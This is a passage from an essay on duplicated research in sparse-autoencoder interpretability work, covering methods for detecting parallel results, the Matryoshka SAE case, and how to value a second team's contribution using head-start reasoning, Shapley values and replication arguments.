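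To keep the number of comparisons fixed, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, took 300 papers a year for each of eight fields, including machine learning, and compared each paper with 3,000 from the previous five years. The average share of a paper's text that closely resembled earlier work rose from 0.43 per cent in 2015–2020 to 1.34 per cent in 2025. Only about 5 per cent of the matched pairs had a detectable citation between them.

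Doron-Arad and Mossel then used a language model to pick out matched passages that made essentially the same scientific claim. They found about 26 such pairs a year in 2015–2020 and 139 in 2025. If repeated claims are becoming more common across science, a rise in interpretability wouldn't by itself suggest that SAEs were the cause. But a paper that repeats an old claim can still have a new main finding. The increase in matched pairs also coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, which Doron-Arad and Mossel consider a plausible contributor, though they don't claim to know the main cause. Because they compared each paper with only a sample of earlier work, their figures show a trend but can't be used to calculate a duplication rate.

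Conference organisers already make similar comparisons on a much larger scale. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) describes how the organisers of one AI conference looked for authors who had submitted the same work twice. They had similarity scores, computed from titles and abstracts, for all 502 million pairs of main-track submissions. They could use such scores to look for parallel results among pairs with no shared author, but people would have to check the matches, because even a program that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a million would report about 500 false duplicates.

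### Would these methods find the Matryoshka pair?

The two Matryoshka posts of December 2024 are a useful test case because there is good evidence that the teams worked independently on the same method.

| Method | Would it find the pair? |
|---|---|
| Shared citations (Bikard) | Probably not, because later authors can cite the joint paper instead of the two posts |
| Same reference displaced (Li and colleagues) | No, because the data cover journal articles up to 2020 |
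| Similar future vectors (Kim and colleagues) | No, unless someone added forum posts to the citation data |
| Similar future vectors with no mutual citation (Huang) | No, because the posts were not ICLR submissions, and an acknowledgement could count as a citation |
| Similar passages (Doron-Arad and Mossel) | No, because each paper is compared only with work from earlier years |
| A search for the words "concurrent", "parallel" or "independent" | Yes, if it includes forum posts |

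A text comparison could find the pair if researchers added forum posts and compared work from the same month. Of the current methods, only the crudest, searching papers for declarations of concurrent work, would find it. That would take little work, since a program could search every interpretability paper and a person could read the matches.

Such a count would need careful interpretation. Usually only one side declares the overlap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged Taggart, and Adams and colleagues acknowledged Simon and Zou, but a team that publishes first may not know it has a rival. Counting declarations would therefore miss about half the papers involved, plus any pairs that neither side acknowledged. It would also include mistaken or loose declarations, like that of the enzyme paper that called an earlier study "parallel work".

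Researchers may also have changed how often they acknowledge parallel work. Suppose 6 per cent of projects have a parallel result every year. If a third of those projects declared it in 2023 and two-thirds in 2026, the share of papers with a declaration would double from 2 to 4 per cent, even though duplication had not changed. Faster posting could raise or lower the count, because a team that hears of a rival's result before finishing may add a note about concurrent work, or may change its project and have no parallel result to declare.

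### How to make a proper count

A census could begin with a random sample of projects from each year. Starting with the cases people remember would exaggerate the rate of duplication, because striking cases are easier to recall, such as two teams choosing the name "Matryoshka" a week apart. The sample should include published papers, workshop papers, forum posts and rejected submissions. Huang found that 71 per cent of the papers ICLR rejected did not reappear in the databases searched, though some may have returned under new titles. ICLR keeps its rejected submissions public, so they could partly serve the same purpose as the unpublished structures in the Protein Data Bank.

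For each sampled project, someone would summarize the main finding in a sentence and search for similar work from about a year before to a year after. Two readers could then judge whether the findings match without seeing the teams' names. They should apply both a strict rule and a generous one, because the answer depends heavily on the rule. To separate parallel results from rediscoveries and follow-on work, the people running the census would have to ask each team when it started and when it first heard of the other result. They could check some of the answers against dated code and drafts. They should also ask teams what they gave up after someone else published.

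There may be too few projects to measure changes in the duplication rate precisely. A census would need about 430 projects from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent at the usual significance level. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 140 mechanistic interpretability papers at five conferences over three years, and only 13 of those were from 2023. Forum posts and workshops would add many more, but a modest change in the early years may still be impossible to detect. Comparing projects that used shared tools with projects that did not would divide the sample further.

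### What researchers say about crowding

Without a count of duplicated results, people have relied on their impressions. One forum reader saw "multiple discovery" in the two SAE papers of autumn 2023 and concluded that slowing the research would require stopping every team. But if only the easiest results attract several teams, stopping one team could still delay the harder results.

Researchers' reports about their own projects are better evidence. Jacob Dunefsky, the transcoder paper's lead author, said that another group was working on the same problem. This suggests overlapping work, but it doesn't establish that the other group reached the same result. The reply to Nabeshima's Matryoshka post is stronger evidence because its writer described a nearly finished project that used the same method.

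Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, has said that he avoids plain SAE projects. His choice is evidence of crowding only if crowding is the reason for it. Researchers might also avoid SAEs because they seem unpromising, which was the main reason Smith and colleagues at DeepMind deprioritized them.

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, considers the field probably too popular relative to other research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. This is a judgement about where the next researcher would do the most good, and it does not establish that teams are duplicating results. The teams could all be making different discoveries of little value, and even a field with many duplicates could merit more researchers if its remaining problems were important enough.

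These reports are not independent. Nanda co-wrote the transcoders work with Dunefsky and worked on the second Matryoshka post, so one circle of colleagues may account for several of them. People are also more likely to mention a close call than the absence of one. In structural biology, where the risk of being scooped could be checked, researchers greatly overestimated it. The reports establish that some overlap occurred and that experienced people took crowding seriously, but they aren't enough to estimate how often overlap occurred or to show that it became more frequent.

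### What researchers do about it

One way to make a duplicate more useful is to compare it with the other project afterward. In October 2023, a member of Cunningham's team published a comparison of the team's SAE paper with Anthropic's, covering differences in the models, the parts of the models studied, the SAE designs, the training and the tests. The writer regarded the two projects as a form of replication and hoped the comparison would help someone combine the best of both. The writer also warned that it might contain mistakes, and Anthropic had not had a chance to comment before publication. Such a post takes far less work than another experiment, and it saves later readers from working out which differences matter.

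Teams can also merge, as the Matryoshka teams did. A merger prevents further duplication, but by then both teams have done much of the work. If mergers became more common, the number of duplicate papers could fall while the amount of duplicated work stayed the same.

Early, informal reports can prevent more wasted work than finished papers because they reach other teams sooner. The forum test on OthelloGPT spared the second group a write-up, but that group had already run its experiments, and its reply gave no figures. A short note with the figures would have taken little extra effort and preserved most of the second project's value. The same early report could save a team that has not yet started from doing the whole project.

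Researchers can also move to neglected problems, as Heimersheim might, given how he chooses projects. DeepMind's team turned towards practical safety tasks, and Sharkey worked on parameter decomposition. Such moves reduce duplication only if researchers choose different problems. A problem that looks neglected to one researcher may look neglected to many others for the same reasons, and they may not learn of each other's work until it is published, because teams seldom announce a project before it has results.

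## What duplication does to the counterfactual value of a contribution

A team that sees a rival publish the same result may conclude that its own work added nothing. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that leads to this conclusion. Bostrom describes a discovery as an act that makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. What the discoverer contributes is only the time gained, which can be worth little even if the information is important. If a field gains v from each week that it has a result, a team's work is worth

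v × (date the next team would have published − date this team published).

A team that publishes second contributes nothing on this measure.

The researcher John Wentworth applies similar reasoning to the history of science in *Leading the parade* (2024). Newton and Leibniz developed calculus at about the same time, so he concludes that neither made it arrive much sooner. He compares such people to someone walking at the front of a parade, who seems to lead it but has no influence on its route.

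### Estimating the head start

The dates of three pairs of SAE results allow a rough estimate of the time gained.

| Result | Gap between the first two teams | Wait if neither had published |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs find interpretable features in language models (2023) | Under five weeks | Unknown |
| An encoder that separates a feature's strength from whether it is active (April 2024) | Two days | Five to ten weeks, until TopK |
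| Matryoshka SAEs (December 2024) | About a week | About two months, until the CLIP version |

By the simple argument, Cunningham's team gave the field interpretable SAE features less than five weeks sooner than it would otherwise have had them, and Nabeshima gave it nested dictionaries a week sooner. The last column counts substitutes loosely, because TopK and the CLIP version did only roughly the same job as the designs they stand in for.

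Bostrom allows that getting a solution slightly sooner can be very valuable if people use it at once or if it makes other important and urgent work possible. A reader of Haggstrom's post gave an example where timing mattered much less. Google's search engine originally relied on a theorem that was about a century old. If mathematicians had proved it fifty years later, Google would have lost nothing, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered.

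Other researchers took up Matryoshka SAEs within months. The protein-structure study adapted the design in March 2025. In May, *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) credited both December posts and compared nested SAEs with a method that prunes an ordinary SAE. If Nabeshima had published a week later, these projects would have started at most a week later, and perhaps at the same time.

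A small head start can still be worth a lot. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a forum discussion that Wentworth began in April 2024, one reader imagined a science that makes one important discovery a year, each worth $1 billion a year, in a fixed sequence. Making one of them a year early brings all the later ones forward too, which adds $1 billion in every following year. A head start of one week adds about $19 million a year. This assumes that each later discovery is held up by the one before it. The 2023 pair fits that assumption better than the Matryoshka pair, because nobody could repair faults in SAEs for language models before such SAEs existed.

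### Removing one team or both

Haggstrom agrees with much of Bostrom's view but points out an odd consequence. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Haggstrom supposes for the sake of argument that they worked independently, that a second proof has no extra value, and that the next proof would have taken another ten years, though he calls the second assumption plainly false and the third pure speculation. Each proof is then worthless, because the field would have had the other one that day anyway, but together they would have brought the result forward by ten years.

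The same thing happens when the dates differ slightly. Suppose that Lisbon publishes a week before Osaka, a third team would have published a year after Osaka, and each week of having the result is worth 1. The field would lose 1 without Lisbon, nothing without Osaka, and 53 without both. The individual values add up to only 1 of the 53 that the field gained from the two teams.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides the total value among the contributors. It averages what each team adds over every possible order of arrival. If Lisbon comes first, it adds 53 and Osaka adds 0. If Osaka comes first, it adds 52 and Lisbon adds 1. The averages are 27 for Lisbon and 26 for Osaka, which add up to the total of 53. By the same method, Newton and Leibniz each get half the value of calculus.

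The right figure depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether to support Osaka, knowing that Lisbon is about to finish, should use 0. A funder deciding whether anyone should study the problem should use 53. The Shapley value divides credit afterwards and can mislead a team choosing a project. If Osaka had done other work worth 10 instead, the field would have gained a total of 63 rather than 53. But a team that wants credit would prefer 26 to 10 and stay in the race, much as the researchers do in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model.

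### How close was a third team?

The size of the joint loss depends on who else was close to the discovery. Wentworth argues that if two people made a discovery at about the same time, it would be surprising if nobody else was close to it. One reader disagreed, doubting that more than about five people in Newton's time could have invented calculus. The reader also noted that nobody else published on natural selection in the year and a half between Darwin and Wallace's joint announcement and *On the Origin of Species*. That is weak evidence, because anyone close to the idea would have had little reason to publish once it had been announced.

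For SAE designs, the record mostly supports Wentworth's view. In both the shrinkage and Matryoshka cases, a third team produced something similar within about ten weeks, so the field might have lost little even without the first two teams. There is no record of a third team for the 2023 pair.

A short gap between duplicate results can also make the first team's contribution look smaller than it was, because the team may have helped a rival by talking about the idea before it was fully developed. SAE designers were closely connected, so this could have happened without anyone noticing.

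### A second result as a replication

Haggstrom's assumption that a second proof adds nothing is even less plausible for a second experiment, because experiments can go wrong in ways that readers can't check from the paper. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda described the two Matryoshka projects as natural replications of each other.

Suppose that a new SAE design has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, an experiment gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, an experiment still gives a positive result 20 per cent of the time. One positive result makes the odds 4 to 1 that the design works, or 80 per cent. A second, independent one makes them 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The second team has added 14 percentage points of confidence, although it published nothing new. A negative result from the second team would have brought the chance back to 50 per cent, and other teams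 would have had a warning before they built on the design.

The gain is smaller if the two teams can make the same mistake. If half of the false positives come from a flaw that misleads both teams, two positive results raise the chance to only about 85 per cent. Unpublished failures also weaken the evidence. If ten teams tried the design and only the two that succeeded reported their results, two successes are what one would expect from a design that doesn't work.

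A planned replication could provide the same confidence, often with less work, because the second team wouldn't have to reinvent the method. But it might never happen, since researchers get more credit for new results. Parallel teams also have no published answer to aim for while they work. It therefore seems fair to count the replication as part of the second team's contribution, valued at about the amount of work a planned replication would take rather than the work that went into the whole project.

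### The parts that later work uses

Two teams with the same main finding usually make different choices, and later researchers may prefer those of the team that published second. The joint Matryoshka paper adopted the second team's fixed sizes. Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had left open how to combine nesting with TopK designs, but Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had already combined the two using BatchTopK. The second team also did not re-sort the features during training. Nabeshima then re-examined the evidence for re-sorting and reported in the comments that training without it was simpler and seemed to reconstruct the activations slightly better.

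In the 2023 pair, Anthropic published second, but later designers usually started from its version, which had separate weights for the encoder and decoder. In both cases, the simple argument implies that the work of the team whose choices lasted had no counterfactual value.

The value of those choices depends on how soon someone else would have made them. Cunningham's team already knew the case for separate weights, so the field might have switched within months anyway. But early choices can persist. A reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of lead in petrol. Other substances can raise a fuel's octane rating, and if one of them had caught on first, people would have suffered much less brain damage. A default setting in a popular SAE library could persist in the same way.

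The second team also understands the result without having to learn it from a paper. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* argues that duplicated time is wasted. One reader replied that none of it is, because two groups that understand a discovery well are more likely to build on it and to branch out in different directions. "None" seems too strong, since reading *Towards Monosemanticity* takes far less time than repeating the work. But the Matryoshka teams later did further work together, which would have been harder if only one of them had known the method well.

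### What the pair had in common

When several teams reach the same result, it is better evidence of how many people could have taken the last step than of how many could have taken the earlier ones. Two teams had SAEs working on language models within about ten months of the interim report. This suggests that many people could have taken that step, but it doesn't show how many could have written the report.

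Under Sempere's measure, if a job needs one organisation and either of two equally good applicants, the organisation gets two-thirds of the value and each applicant gets a sixth. By analogy, if both 2023 teams needed the interim report and either could have done the rest, the report would get four times as much credit as either team. These shares depend on how one counts the teams. If the two teams had merged before starting, they would get half the credit instead of a third between them. A reader of Wentworth's post raised this as a general weakness of the measure. It matters in this field because rivals sometimes become co-authors.

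When a result depends on a chain of necessary steps, the simple counterfactual values of those steps can also add up to more than the result's total value. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of a donor who gives $1 million because one organisation persuaded her to give and another found the charities. The donor and both organisations were necessary, so each can claim the full $1 million. If SAEs for language models required the theory of superposition, the suggestion to use SAEs and a team to train them, the counterfactual value of each likewise includes everything that followed.

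Anthropic's team might have arrived at SAEs a little later without the interim report, because it was already looking for a way to undo superposition. The two-thirds share is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

### What a team could know at the start

A team can choose a neglected problem and still have a rival close behind. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the next team is a week behind and an 80 per cent chance that it is a year behind. The expected head start is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 52, or about 42 weeks. On a popular problem with the chances reversed, it is about 11 weeks. But the team on the popular problem can still end up with the longer head start, and judging by the outcome would then reward the worse choice.

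For this reason, a reader of Wentworth's post wanted to reward people who make a serious effort to do what would otherwise go undone, even if someone else turns out to have done it too. Another reader saw his proposal as a way to make credit depend less on luck, by sharing it among everyone who could have made the discovery at about that time. But Wentworth mainly wanted to learn from history which methods lead to discoveries that nobody else was close to, and for that purpose the outcome matters more than the intention.

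People can easily misjudge how unusual their own ideas are. One reader had published a paper that seemed to depend on a peculiar personal view of its subject, and two years later someone else independently produced the same idea and the same figures. In the Matryoshka case, both teams could have guessed that someone else might try the idea, because a paper had described absorption three months earlier and the 2022 Matryoshka method was well known. They probably couldn't have guessed that the other team would publish within a week.

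### Which contributions are harder to replace

Repairs to known faults look the most replaceable, because several teams were working on them at once and even the third was only weeks or months behind. This ranking is rough and rests on few examples.

A description of absorption may be harder to replace than a fix for it. Nabeshima cites a 2014 method that also trains a list of numbers so that the early ones are useful without the later ones. The main ingredient of a Matryoshka SAE was available before anyone trained SAEs on language models, but both teams published within three months of the paper on absorption. Until that paper, the field had lacked a clear account of the problem. Haggstrom's reader similarly said that the decisive step towards the theorem behind Google's search engine was thinking of an interesting question. But other teams might also have been about to describe absorption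 and given up when the paper appeared.

When teams apply SAEs to a new kind of model, the main finding seems easy for another team to replace, and the details less so. The two protein studies shared their main finding, but only Simon and Zou found the missing database label, and only Adams and colleagues linked features to heat stability. Without those teams, these two findings might have taken much longer.

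Code for training an SAE was easy to replace, since many teams wrote their own. A library that someone maintains and documents for years is probably harder to replace, because each team can get by with its own code and has little reason to do the extra work for others. Few organisations could afford to produce large public collections of SAEs. One reader in Wentworth's discussion thought that claims of counterfactual impact are more believable when money was the obstacle. Still, Llama Scope appeared in the same year as Gemma Scope, so without Gemma Scope the field would soon have had a large collection anyway, though for a different model.

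The counterfactual value of founding ideas is the hardest to judge. Wentworth looks for a long gap between when the ingredients for a discovery became available and the discovery itself. He thinks Claude Shannon's information theory was hard to replace because the closest earlier work was about twenty years old and nobody had made much progress since. Superposition has a similar gap, since the 2016 paper on word embeddings came six years before *Toy Models of Superposition*, and sparse coding was older still. But few people had reason to study large language models in 2016. A reader in the same discussion raised Merton's possibility that a discovery with only one author had close rivals who never published.

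Other teams had also found that SAE probes did no better than ordinary ones, so the field would have had the evidence without Google DeepMind's experiment. A public decision to leave the method, made by people who had built some of its main tools, would have been harder to replace. One long-standing critic of interpretability remarked that most people who change direction do so quietly. Google DeepMind's team urged other researchers who shared its goals to take the same approach, and Nanda (2025) made the case again in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

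A field that follows that advice and favours projects with measurable goals could lose some of its most valuable work if founding ideas are both hard to replace and hard to justify beforehand. A reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that it is nearly impossible to explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. But the same argument could defend almost any project, so it doesn't help funders choose between them.

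### When a shared method disappoints

Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Crowding into one method can also increase the risk that every team fails, which a comparison of publication dates doesn't show. Suppose ten teams can choose among methods that each have a 60 per cent chance of working. If all ten choose the same method, there is a 40 per cent chance that they all fail. If they divide evenly among five methods that succeed or fail independently, that chance is about 1 per cent. On average, six teams end up with a working method in both cases, but crowding makes complete failure about forty times as likely.

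Crowding can expose a method's flaws sooner. Several teams found weaknesses in SAEs at about the same time, while a method that only two teams had tried might have kept a good reputation for longer. But more teams don't help if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

Matryoshka SAEs rely on the idea that an SAE with few features will learn the general ones cleanly, which may be wrong. In a small experiment, one reader found specific features mixed into the general one. The reader expected this to affect any Matryoshka SAE, including the other team's version, which the reader had not tested. The two teams' agreement that nesting reduces absorption is no evidence against this, because both designs depend on the same idea. Nabeshima replied to the reader that some mixing might be reasonable, and that nobody had a good answer to how an SAE should behave in such cases.

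A team that tries a different method can be valuable even if that method is less promising. Suppose nine teams use a method with a 60 per cent chance of working. A tenth team that joins them will fail if the method fails, and may bring the results forward by only a few days if it works. If the tenth team instead tries an unrelated method with a 30 per cent chance of working, there is a 12 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.3) that its method will be the only one that works.
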